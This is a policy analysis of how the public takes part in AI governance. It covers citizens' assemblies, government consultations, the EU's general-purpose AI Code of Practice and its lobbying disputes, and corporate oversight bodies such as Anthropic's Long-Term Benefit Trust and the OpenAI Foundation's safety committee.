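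The drop in scam advertisements is evidence about the law's effects, regardless of who deserves credit for the law. Shan (2024), in *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules*, reports that platforms can be fined up to NT$25 million (about US$780,000) for not removing a fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of a government notice. Even so, the ministry later planned to penalise Meta for failing to verify Facebook advertisers. Digital Watch's *Taiwan targets Facebook scam ads with new penalties* cites a magazine's estimate that scams cost Taiwanese victims NT$400 million a day, with 70% of the losses tied to Facebook.

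The ministry also discussed the participants' views with international AI companies in April 2024. The companies agreed that AI should be trustworthy and accurate, spoke positively about submitting their language models to a new government evaluation centre, and described tools for labelling AI content that they had introduced or were about to introduce. It is not clear that any of this required them to change their plans.

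### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has run the largest deliberative exercises of any AI developer. The political theorist Hélène Landemore summarises them in an August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in Meta's virtual reality products. Meta organised this forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy. Two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, covered generative AI, including what chatbots should tell users about themselves, how they should handle cultural differences, and how long companies should keep people's data.

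The accounts differ on how many people took part in the later forums. Landemore reports more than 1,000 in each, whereas Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, reports a total of 1,500 people from six countries across the two. Siu is the associate director of the Stanford lab, so she is well informed but has an interest in the method's success. Participants received briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts and policymakers. Siu writes that the recurring result is that people are open to many uses of chatbots as long as companies inform them properly.

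Meta could accept that result without giving up much, and neither Siu nor Landemore names a rule or product that Meta changed because of the forums. Siu wrote after Meta had held three forums and the press had reported on its internal guidelines for its AI. She took the reports as a reminder that a small group often decides behind closed doors how AI behaves. She concludes that voluntary experiments are not enough and wants policymakers to create incentives for deliberation.

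Her lab was also preparing a joint forum on AI agents for autumn 2025, with companies that included Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and PayPal. A joint forum helps because no company has to fear that following the public's advice will put it at a disadvantage to the others taking part. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the companies she lists.

### The Belgian and British panels

Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, where national ministers pass EU laws, in the first half of 2024. During that time, its government convened 60 residents chosen by lot, who spent three weekends writing a vision of how the EU should handle AI. They had far more time to learn than the participants in Taiwan, who had one afternoon. But EU negotiators had already agreed on the text of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could at best influence how governments applied the law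 or what they did next.

The People's Panel on AI in Britain was smaller still, with 11 members of the public. Connected by Data, a campaign group, brought them together in the autumn of 2023 to follow the public events held around the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Their recommendations included giving citizens a central role in governing AI. The panel was not part of the summit, and no government had promised to respond to it. A panel of 11 has an 80% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population, so it cannot represent the country. It can show that ordinary people can follow the arguments after a few days, which some critics of participation doubt.

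Neither sponsor had arranged for the recommendations to reach anyone who still had a related decision to make. The Belgian government could have held the same three weekends a year earlier at no extra cost, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act.

### Proposals for global deliberation

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for citizens' assemblies on AI. No single country's assembly can represent everyone an AI model affects. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a permanent global assembly that was then being set up, with climate change as its first subject.

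Landemore now thinks there may be too little time to begin with a global assembly. The plan in her August essay has three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the one before:

- AI models ask people around the world what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. The organisers publish a short draft within months and report regional differences separately.
- People from many countries discuss the draft with each other online, helped by AI facilitators, and revise it.
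- Countries hold citizens' assemblies, and referendums where possible. A global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, then ratifies, amends or replaces the text.

For the first tier, she would use the companies' own chatbots, because ChatGPT and Gemini each have around a billion users and no government can reach that many people in a week. She concedes that those users may not represent humanity, and compares the result to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected. But that correction often took more than a century, and she wants to start with chatbots because she thinks there may be very little time.

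The second proposal concerns how fast companies should develop AI. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down, and both promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) use the stag hunt, a problem from game theory, to explain why agreement may not be enough. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If any one of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. They would all rather catch the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a hare too.

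Some invented numbers show how this works for two AI developers. The table gives the value of each outcome to the first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First developer holds back | 4 | 0 |
| First developer races | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better only when p is above two-thirds. Confidence that every rival will hold back is harder to maintain as their number grows. With four rivals who are each 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just below the two-thirds threshold. More trustworthy information about what rivals are doing could therefore change the outcome without forcing anyone to slow down.

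This depends on the 3 in the table being smaller than the 4. If a developer thinks that racing ahead of a cautious rival is worth 5, it will race whatever it expects the rival to do. That is a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance doesn't solve. Landemore and Tang believe the real situation is a stag hunt, because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. An executive or a government that considers catastrophe unlikely will see a prisoner's dilemma instead. So their proposal works only if the most important developers and governments already take the danger seriously.

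Landemore and Tang call for verification and a credible witness. They argue that when a company picks its own evaluators and writes the thresholds they use, their findings can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and national governments. Choosing members by lot would make it hard to accuse them of working for one side. But a teacher from Brazil can't tell whether a data centre in China or Texas is secretly training a model, so the assembly would have to rely on inspectors whom every government trusts. An assembly is therefore better suited to deciding on an acceptable pace of AI development than to checking that everyone keeps to it.

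The third initiative, the Citizens' Track on AI, is less ambitious and further along. It campaigns to make community assemblies and global deliberation a regular part of international decisions on AI. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. The campaign published a white paper around the time of its events in Geneva in July 2026, and then recommendations for the next round of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

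Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) had earlier set out several forms such a process could take. In one, partners around the world hold local dialogues following a common plan and combine the findings in a global report. In another, experts get a budget to commission existing assemblies to consider AI, for example by asking a permanent climate assembly about AI's environmental effects. Both would cost less than a new global body. But governments at the UN dialogue do not have to act on what the communities tell them.

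### Speed

A sponsor can run a panel quickly by accepting less deliberation. In Taiwan, 46 days passed between the experts' meeting on the briefing materials and the event. Participants learned little in one afternoon, and their average score on a short quiz rose by only about half a question. Three weekends would probably have taught them more, but would be too slow for a release decision due the following week.

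An assembly that is too slow to make an urgent decision can still do useful work before or after it. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that one assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and a later one could review whether they acted legitimately. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* treats slowness as a possible benefit because deliberation gives people time to consider safety, though this is persuasive only if every developer has to wait.

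### Setting the agenda

The sponsors of the Taiwanese and Meta exercises chose the questions, which were about labels, chatbots and platforms. None of the published results covers what risk of catastrophe the public would tolerate, yet company leaders regularly answer that question. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. An assembly could consider which bad things the public should accept, and how many.

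Landemore's first tier has the same weakness, because the companies that own the chatbots would host a consultation on what they should never be allowed to do. The UN would take charge only in the third tier, after the companies' models had produced the first draft. One remedy is to have an independent body write the questions and let participants add to them. Members of the Taiwanese groups raised their own subjects, such as whether citizens should help make AI policy alongside experts, but only as questions for the speakers.

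### AI summaries of what people said

A consultation of hundreds of millions of people has to use AI to summarise their answers. Rose (2026) is enthusiastic about this, arguing in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that AI can make public engagement more representative and more nuanced. Landemore is more worried. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 AI models with people in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average person's and tended to be less diverse than those of people worldwide. A summary by such a model could leave out the views that a global consultation was supposed to find.

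She suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned. But if the models share a bias, the record will look like agreement. As with OpenAI's proposed rule changes, it would be safer to check each summary with a random sample of the people it covers, separately for each region and language.

Some projects go beyond summarising and use AI to simulate citizens, which would remove the need to recruit people but leave no real participants to object if a summary is wrong. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes a critique by Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels of simulations that replace genuine participation.

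### Power to enforce

Landemore accepts that no court could enforce the global constitution she has in mind. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many signatories violate daily but has gained influence over decades because campaigners and governments cite it. She also expects countries and companies that refuse to take part to lose access to joint research and deals on computer chips. However, someone would have to enforce that exclusion, and the countries and companies with the most chips would lose the least from it.

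*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a more practical way to give a panel power, through federal contracts. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans, serving for two years, would choose three sets of rules for AI models from those submitted by developers, research organisations and public petitions. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. No company would have to comply, but few would want to give up so much business. The council could not write its own rules, and experts from government and industry would prepare its three months of training, so companies would still have some influence over its choice. The plan would also depend on the government being willing to turn down a cheaper or better model that followed the wrong rules.

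In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, was divided over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different species. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how the city asked a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, to study the question. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with safeguards, much as leading scientists had proposed. The article credits the resulting clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry to Cambridge, though having Harvard and MIT there must also have helped.

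The board had a specific question, and Cambridge had authority over what happened within its boundaries. A city has much less control over AI companies, which can train a model in one place and release it everywhere. A national government has more, because it can set conditions on data centres, on its own contracts and on sales within its borders. To give an assembly's view on acceptable risk real force, the government could promise beforehand to make the assembly's risk limit one of those conditions.

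## Government consultations and jointly written codes

Most governments that want outside views on AI policy ask for them in writing, which is cheaper than convening an assembly. In a consultation, a public body publishes a proposal or a list of questions and invites anyone to comment. Nobody selects the participants, so the answers come from whoever heard about the call and had time to reply. The European Union has gone further and invited outsiders to help write a code for the most capable AI models.

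### From the call for comments to the response

Officials first decide what to ask, and usually publish a background paper. They set a deadline, collect the comments and often put them online. Staff then sort the comments into themes and summarise them for whoever makes the decision. In a well-run consultation, the government explains which suggestions it accepted and why it rejected the others.

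Public views can be lost at every stage of a consultation. Most people never hear about the call for comments, and those who do may find it too demanding to answer. In 2024 a US agency asked 9 main questions about AI with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few of them. When staff condense hundreds of pages into a few themes, they may leave out an unusual objection. Even a comment that is included in the summary may have no effect on the final text, and without a detailed response, the person who wrote it won't know whether it did.

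Legal language is another obstacle, since the meaning of a clause can depend on a definition in a different section. People who get past it can make useful comments. In *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), 24 people with little knowledge of two AI bills explored them with an AI tool that explained the text. When asked what they would change, they mostly raised practical questions that would matter to a legislator, such as what a bill covered, how its licensing would work and who would enforce it. But they rarely opened the passages the tool cited, so they would probably have missed any mistakes in its explanations.

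### Australia, the United States and Colombia

Aaronson and Moreno compared three consultations from 2023 and 2024. Australia asked about a discussion paper on responsible AI, and Colombia asked about a draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about powerful models that anyone can download and modify.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
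|---|---|---|---|
| Time to comment | About nine weeks | About five weeks | Nine days |
| Submissions | 510, of which 447 are public | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% |
| Companies | 24% | 9% | 25% |
| Non-profits | 14% | 5% | 4% |
| What followed | Interim response after five months | Report after about four months | Final roadmap after six days |

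This amounts to roughly one submission for every 50,000 Australians, 700,000 Colombians or 1 million Americans. Low numbers matter less in a consultation than in a poll, because one engineer who spots a flaw in a proposal can be more useful than a thousand people who like it. It matters more if whole groups are missing, and in Colombia only three of the 73 responses came from civil society organisations. The figures for individuals are hard to compare because Colombia's form sorted people by the sector they worked in, so a professor writing on her own behalf counted as academia.

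Aaronson and Moreno describe the American respondents as insiders rather than the broad public. This is only partly convincing, because 241 of the respondents were individuals and a third of those were anonymous. Some gave an occupation, such as artist or systems engineer. The anonymous respondents strongly favoured open models, so they probably had a stake in the outcome. However, many people with a stake in a policy have no influence in Washington.

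To rate the governments, the researchers added two steps between Consult and Involve on the participation spectrum. A government reaches "Acknowledge" when it recognises that it has received comments, and "Responsive" when it acts on them. All three governments reached Acknowledge but not Responsive.

These identical ratings hide a large difference. Australia published what it had heard and linked public concerns to specific measures. In response to submissions asking for specialist oversight, it set up a temporary expert group to help design AI safeguards and promised to consider a permanent one. Those submissions came from the software company Salesforce, an insurers' association and an anonymous individual, among others. Australia also held a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables, which together had 549 participants, more than the number of written submissions. Interest may have been unusually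 high because a royal commission was reporting at the time on Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully used an algorithm to claim back welfare payments.

The other two consultations had much less visible effect. NTIA head Alan Davidson said in a speech on 21 March 2024 that the agency had "listened to concerns", but the comment period did not close until 27 March. The agency's July report mentioned the consultation but did not show how the comments had influenced the report. Colombia released its draft roadmap two days before its consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry later told Aaronson and Moreno by email that its staff had analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones, but the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content, with no changes marked.

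The researchers conclude that none of the three governments changed its policies because of the comments. This is a little harsh on Australia, whose government said which comments led to its expert group, though the group was a modest result and ran only until September 2024. Only Australia reached even the Consult level, which includes a promise to report what difference the input made. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt views expressed in a consultation.

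### The EU's Code of Practice

In principle, a jointly written code gives outsiders a much larger role. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks, but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The code is voluntary, but as the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains, the European Commission and a board of member states have confirmed that companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

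The Commission's AI Office called for participants in July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts to draft the code. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session in September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included AI developers, companies that build on their models, copyright holders, campaigners and academics. Four groups shared the work. The European Audiovisual Observatory lists their topics as transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical safeguards, and governance. Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale dangers from the most capable models, and the safety rules apply only to companies that provide such models.

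The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025. After each draft, participants could comment in a working-group meeting or, for about two weeks, in writing. The second draft came only five weeks after the first. In the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the experts warned that feedback they had included might not remain in the final Code, and that they might not yet have reached the passages that were unchanged. Participants whose comments had made no difference therefore could not tell whether the experts had rejected them or not yet considered them.

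### Separate meetings with developers

The AI Office gave developers a second way to influence the Code by inviting them to separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round, in addition to the meetings open to everyone. It invited them because they were the companies the Code was for. Campaigners objected, most fully in *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying. The investigation relies partly on anonymous insiders, and the Commission had not answered the groups' questions by the time they published it. But the Commission confirms in its own account that the separate workshops took place.

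According to the campaigners, 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops. Around 350 other organisations could attend only the crowded general meetings. They submitted questions in advance through a website where others could vote for the questions, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. During the meetings, participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could only react with emojis. The European Commission says in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* that participants could give verbal feedback and answer the chairs' polls. Both accounts may be accurate, because people could apply for speaking slots, though the deadline sometimes passed before they had seen the document they wanted to discuss.

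Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. A participant from the free-expression group Article 19 said the organisers were by then telling them that only minor changes were possible. In June 2025, as the drafting neared its end, Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access (*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

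Another complaint concerned the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the process. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took it to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. Wavestone, the lead consultancy, had won a partnership award from Microsoft, and Google and Meta were corporate members of another partner, the think tank CEPS. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties were not illegal or automatically a conflict of interest, but could be a democratic problem. The investigation did not identify a slanted summary, but participants would find one very hard to detect, which is a good reason to give the job to someone without such ties.

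The Commission had a reasonable case for meeting developers separately, since they know most about how their models work and a voluntary code achieves little if nobody signs it. The need for signatures also gave developers leverage, and Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google complained in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. This was true but misleading, since 350 organisations on mute can easily have less influence than 15 companies in a workshop. On the participation spectrum, developers seem to have been close to Collaborate, while most other participants were at Consult.

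### What changed between the drafts

The clearest change to a safety provision concerns large-scale illegal discrimination by AI models. The table shows how its status changed and the comments that supported each change.

| Version | Status of large-scale illegal discrimination | Comments in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | A systemic risk that providers had to assess | |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional, unless it is reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities | Google and Microsoft |
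| Final Code, July 2025 | Not on the fixed list, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they draw up a list of their own | Civil society groups and members of the European Parliament wanted stronger protection |

Google and Microsoft had each asked EU governments, in identical words, to make the risk of harmful bias and discrimination optional, and the third draft did so. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the AI Act itself mentions this risk. The experts had therefore made optional a risk that elected legislators had specifically named.

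According to *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, an analysis by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the final version "tries to split the difference". Providers must assess the risks on a fixed list, which still leaves out fundamental rights, and must also look for other risks that could be systemic. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) confirms that this search must consider risks to fundamental rights. The rights groups therefore recovered part of what they had lost, but each provider must judge whether discrimination by its own model is serious enough to count as a systemic risk.

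The order of events suggests that the companies' comments mattered, but doesn't prove it. The experts may have had their own reasons. For instance, they may have thought that discrimination depends mostly on how other businesses use a model, and that those businesses were better placed to check for it. A published list of the main comments, with a reason for accepting or rejecting each, would have helped settle the question.

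The think tank interface calls outside assessment of models before release arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting. Industry representatives opposed making it mandatory, but according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the third draft made it harder for providers to exempt themselves. The institute welcomed that change but criticised the draft for covering fewer risks than the first and for apparently weakening whistleblower protection.

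IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that industry groups mostly found the final text too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. The drafters of the safety chapter defended it as "the best framework of its kind in the world" in a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. They may well be right, given how little the companies' own safety frameworks had contained. But even after ten months of drafting with about 1,000 participants, the Code still lets each developer write its own framework for assessing the risks from its models and decide whether those risks are "acceptable".

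### Closed forums in the US Senate

The EU published its drafts, so outsiders could at least see what had changed after the private workshops. The US Senate was much less open in 2023, when its majority leader, Chuck Schumer, organised nine "AI Insight Forums" at which technology executives spoke to senators without the press or the public present. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), two policy advocates, write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the Senate has never released a full record of the discussions. The meetings led to a report that emphasised new funding for AI and, in their view, contained little about safeguards.

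Hickok and Rotenberg had objected at the time. In June 2023, they and the youth group Encode Justice asked Schumer to publish the briefing materials and open future meetings to the public. On 30 November 2026, after the Democrats had won a Senate majority in the midterms, Hickok and Rotenberg repeated the demand to whoever would lead the Senate next. They want public hearings early in the new Congress, with witnesses such as workers, teachers, parents, independent scientists and people whom AI systems have harmed. They also want a clear timetable for legislation.

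They argue that the secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills, because the press and the public understood little about the proposals or why they were needed. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations. The secrecy may have made some difference, but open hearings would not have guaranteed a law. Hickok herself testified before a House committee in March 2023 that the country lacked the laws it needed, and she thinks it still does.

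A better argument for open hearings is that they create a record. If an executive tells senators in public that a company would accept mandatory safety tests, journalists can quote that promise if the company later lobbies against the tests. Senators may get franker answers in private, and they could still hold closed sessions on details that would help an attacker. The 9/11 Commission, before which Rotenberg has also testified, held public hearings even though it dealt with national security.

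Public hearings, however, would not give most people a say. A committee chooses its witnesses and its questions, and everyone else can only watch. This puts the general public at the Inform level of the participation spectrum. Witnesses are closer to the Consult level, so it matters whether the committee invites a teacher or a parent as well as a chief executive.

### Objections that never entered the record

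A documented process with several public meetings can still miss the most important objection. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, an algorithm that scores a family's risk when someone calls the county's child-welfare hotline to report possible abuse or neglect. The county, which had commissioned an outside ethical review, presented the whole process as a model of responsible AI governance.

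For *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) read 22 official documents on three American cases, eight of them about Allegheny, and noted who appeared as a speaker, how officials described people's input, and what was missing. The county wrote that community engagement had been "a priority" and that it had held six meetings about the project. But the outside stakeholders it named were mostly professionals, including caseworkers, service providers, foundations and a family court judge. The families whose data went into the tool do not appear as participants in any of the documents.

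In interviews with researchers, some affected families objected to the tool's premise because it treated signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child. None of the official documents lists this objection among the suggestions about the design, even as one the county considered and rejected. At the community meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect new data, and presenters assured them that it used only data the county already had. The ethical review stated that it was hard to imagine an objection to using the most accurate tool available. A later evaluation checked accuracy and racial disparities. Officials could answer all of these questions without asking whether the county should score families this way at all.

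### The "legibility trap"

Pandey and Saxena call the mechanism behind this the legibility trap. They draw on the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify society into categories that officials can administer. In their account, the trap has three parts:

- An agency can account only for the participation it has recorded.
- It decides which categories to record before it meets anyone, for example in procurement documents or reporting templates.
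- The objections that would restrict it most, such as a demand not to use a system at all, do not fit those categories.

Suppose a county's feedback form has headings for accuracy, privacy and ease of use. A mother says the county should not treat her as a suspect because she once received food assistance. An official might file this under privacy, and the county would respond with stronger data protection. Everyone involved may have acted in good faith, and the report would truthfully state that the county had listened to residents, but the county would not have addressed her objection.

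The evidence fits this account but doesn't rule out simpler ones. The county may not have wanted to hear that it should abandon a project it had already paid for, in which case better categories wouldn't have helped. Documents also show only what officials wrote down, so a parent may have raised the objection at a meeting and no one recorded it. One of the researchers who reported the families' views in 2019 was also the lead author of a 2017 report on developing the tool. People close to the project therefore heard the objection, although by then the tool had been in use for years.

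The trap can be escaped. The residents in Arnstein's Denver example rejected the premise of the consumer education programme, and officials dropped it. Among Pandey and Saxena's cases, Oakland in California did better than Allegheny because the law there requires the city council to consider an independent privacy commission's advice before approving surveillance technology. The council must also find that the benefits outweigh the costs. However, the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police of withholding documents the commission had requested.

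### From one county to advanced models

The Allegheny case applies best to how organisers frame questions about advanced AI. People who think no company should build a more powerful model had no obvious place to say so in the NTIA's 52 sub-questions on open models, the EU's four working groups or OpenAI's ranking study. Organisers could record every answer accurately and still leave that view out of their reports.

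Otherwise, the cases are very different. The families in Allegheny were a small group with little power, and few people outside the county had heard of their objection. Calls to slow or stop the development of advanced AI appear in national polls and newspapers, so a government can't plausibly claim not to have heard them. A private developer may also have no duty to document participation. Pandey and Saxena studied only local government in the United States, and they say their argument is untested in other settings.

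Their mechanism also doesn't explain the most important change to the EU's Code. Discrimination had its own entry in the list of risks, and rights groups defended that entry in the drafters' own terms. The entry became optional after two large companies asked for this, which looks more like ordinary lobbying than a problem with categories.

These problems need different remedies. Giving all participants equal access to the drafters and publishing the reasons for each major change would make lobbying easier to detect and resist. To counter the legibility trap, Pandey and Saxena recommend that agencies publicly document demands not to use a system. A consultation on advanced AI could do this by asking whether the government should allow a type of model at all before asking how to regulate it. Officials could still allow it against the wishes of most respondents, but they would have to do so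 publicly.

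## Outside bodies with a formal role in company decisions

People who answer a consultation have no further say once it closes. A few companies have given outsiders a lasting role on a body that can appoint directors, delay a release or overrule staff. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) argues that the public needs ways to challenge a company's decisions as well as contribute to them, because a company that runs a discussion can keep awkward subjects off the agenda. A challenge is more likely to succeed if people can organise, no single group holds all the power, and some of the information comes from outside the company.

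The table compares three bodies that AI developers have set up.

| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | The Foundation's board | The Board's trustees; Meta helped choose the first members |
| What it can see | Notice of major corporate changes; release decisions, normally afterwards | Whatever the company's board receives on safety | The case, and Meta's answers to its questions |
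| What it can decide | Who fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board | Whether to delay or halt a release | Whether a post stays up |
| Who pays | Not specified in Anthropic's description of the Trust | The company supplies staff and resources | A trust fund that Meta set up |
| Link to the public | None | Two elected attorneys general supervise the Foundation | Users can appeal to it |

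### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Shareholders can elect, remove and sue a company's directors, but the general public cannot. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as the reason for creating the Trust in 2023. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit but doesn't make them accountable to the public. The Trust was meant to provide some of that accountability. Its trustees hold a special class of share that lets them choose most of the board.

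Anthropic's own board picked the first five trustees after a year of interviews. According to Anthropic, trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The trustees must consider the interests of people affected by Anthropic's conduct, but those people can't replace them.

Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board when the Trust chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant in early October and that the chief executive breaks ties. With six directors, the Trust's three appointees could not outvote the other three, who included the chief executive, Dario Amodei, because he would have had the casting vote. The trustees can restore the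 majority by filling the seat.

Accounts of the Trust's power differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the Trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly and works through the directors it appoints. The second description fits most of what Anthropic has published. Anthropic's safety framework requires the Trust's approval for a few Risk Reports, but otherwise trustees who dislike a release would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which would be slow in the week of a launch. Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and stay out of day-to-day decisions.

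Shareholders can also change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. loops found no such provision in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and concludes that it must be in the trust agreement. That agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check how large the majority has to be.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public may make this override harder to use. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. If those votes count toward the override, no majority could form without the founders. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how the arrangement protects Anthropic from investor pressure. This should make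 it easier to delay a profitable but dangerous model. But it leaves control with the trustees and the founders, who do not answer to the people a mistake would harm.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of them. The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. When they decide safety and security matters, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and not the shareholders' profits.

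The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. This power is much more direct than the Trust's and, at least on paper, lets the committee apply a stricter risk tolerance than the company's.

The committee has used its authority at least twice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned over the restructuring, quotes testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter said the committee's requests for more information had also caused delays on many other occasions, and he reported no resistance from the company. This is some of the best evidence that such a body has changed a release, but it would be stronger if Kolter or OpenAI had disclosed which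 models were delayed, for how long, and what the company fixed in the meantime.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job. The committee's members work part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have staff to help them oversee the company. The company must supply what the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. So if the committee lacks staff, either it hasn't asked for them or the Foundation hasn't insisted. The group also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier security failures that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has not published its definition of the "safety and security" decisions that the committee may overrule.

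Another weakness was that the two boards were almost identical, so nearly all the Foundation's directors were supervising themselves. In September 2026 Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, must sit only on the Foundation's board.

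That month Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. If he sits only on that board, OpenAI has met the condition in time. Christiano writes in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A company that wanted a compliant overseer would be unlikely to choose him. But he was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, and METR, a nonprofit that now evaluates models for both companies, began as part of a research centre he founded. Each of these choices is sensible, but together they show how few people fill these positions, and a small group of similar people might overlook some harms.

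The attorneys general are the only people in this arrangement whom voters can remove. California's attorney general must get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's control or mission, and can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. The office also meets senior OpenAI staff every quarter. It has no right under the memorandum to approve a release, but it can go to court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

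### Meta's Oversight Board

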